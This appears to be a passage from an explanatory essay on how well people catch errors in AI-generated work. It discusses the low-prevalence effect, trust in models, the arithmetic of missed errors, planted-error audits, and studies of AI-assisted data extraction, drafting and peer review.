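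People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Somebody who has seen a hundred images without a tool tends to give up sooner on the next.

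The two effects can occur together. When a model is usually right, reviewers come to trust it and also go through long stretches with no errors to find.

### Whether better models make reviewers worse

A lower error rate can therefore reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the number they miss can still fall. In the tool experiment, volunteers looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 tools at the higher rate and three of ten at the lower rate. The number missed would fall by over 90%, even though the share missed would more than quadruple.

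In general, if *n* is the number of items, *e* the share with an error and *m* the share of errors that reviewers miss, the number of errors that get through is

$$n\times e\times m$$

Halving the error rate *e* lets more errors through only if the miss rate *m* more than doubles, and *m* can't exceed 100%. For reviewers who already miss 65% of errors, as the physicians did at best, *m* can rise only to about 1.5 times its current level. If the volume stays the same, removing more than 35% of the errors must therefore reduce the number that get past them.

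The volume of output often grows. If a company triples its output and its reviewers miss 40% of errors instead of 20%, the error rate has to fall to a sixth of what it was to keep the number of missed errors constant.

Reviewers also find fewer errors per hour as errors become rarer. Reading 1,000 summaries at 6 minutes each takes 100 hours. If 1% contain an error and the reviewer misses 30% of those, the reviewer finds seven errors, or about one every 14 hours.

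The field data fit the prediction only loosely. Checking removed most of the errors in the speech recognition notes, where errors were common, and physicians missed most of the errors in the patient messages, where they were less common. This is the pattern predicted, but the kinds of error and the people checking also differed. Four of the 18 drafted messages contained an error, so errors were not rare. Misplaced trust, or errors that were hard to recognize, would explain the physicians' results better than low prevalence.

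The software company's results are no easier to interpret. Silent approvals multiplied as AI came to write most of the code, which could reflect growing trust. But each reviewer also had twice as many pull requests to deal with, so overwork could also explain the increase.

A proper test would give the same reviewers similar drafts with planted errors and vary only how often the errors occur. Airport security services do something similar in daily work. They insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, which keeps targets from becoming too rare and shows how many the screeners miss. A law firm could do the same with false citations in internal drafts, as long as it removed them before the drafts went to court.

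### Where checking works well

Checking is most efficient when software narrows down what people have to read. In the audit of scientific references, software flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references. At two minutes each, a person would need 720,000 hours to look up all of them, but 38 hours to look up the flagged ones. This doesn't save time on finding real papers that don't support the claims they're cited for.

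Some omissions are also easy to detect if the reader checks the draft against a list of what it should cover. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers gave a model a set of papers to review, and it wrote a draft that looked competent at first but left out eleven of them. Comparing the draft's references with the list of assigned papers would reveal this in minutes, but someone who read only the draft might never notice.

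Using AI to draft long documents can free plenty of time for checking if drafting used to be most of the work. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut the time needed for a first draft of applications to test new drugs by about 97%. That figure excludes the time experts then spend clarifying the emphasis, completing the content and correcting the terminology. If drafting had taken 100 hours and revision 50, the total would fall from 150 hours to 53, provided that revising the AI's draft took no longer than revising a person's.

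A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and the people writing it must copy figures and other details from each study into a table. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2025) compared the time and accuracy of two ways of doing this in six medical reviews covering 63 studies. A model filled in the table and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same data without the model.

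The model with a human checker was right on 91% of the items, a small gain over the 89% for people working alone. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with the model and 2.7% without it. The model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers had some trouble tracking time consistently. Each item was a specific fact from a known document, so the checker knew where to look. The comparison didn't include the model working alone, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

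Models can also help people review work. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, so an AI reviewer added many valid criticisms that the human panel had missed. A reader would still have to find and discard the other 18%.

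Replacing the whole panel with three AI reviewers worked less well. Together they made only about half of the specific criticisms that the human panel made. They also repeated each other more often, making the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. If AI code reviewers overlap as much, a company that runs three of them gets far less than three independent opinions.
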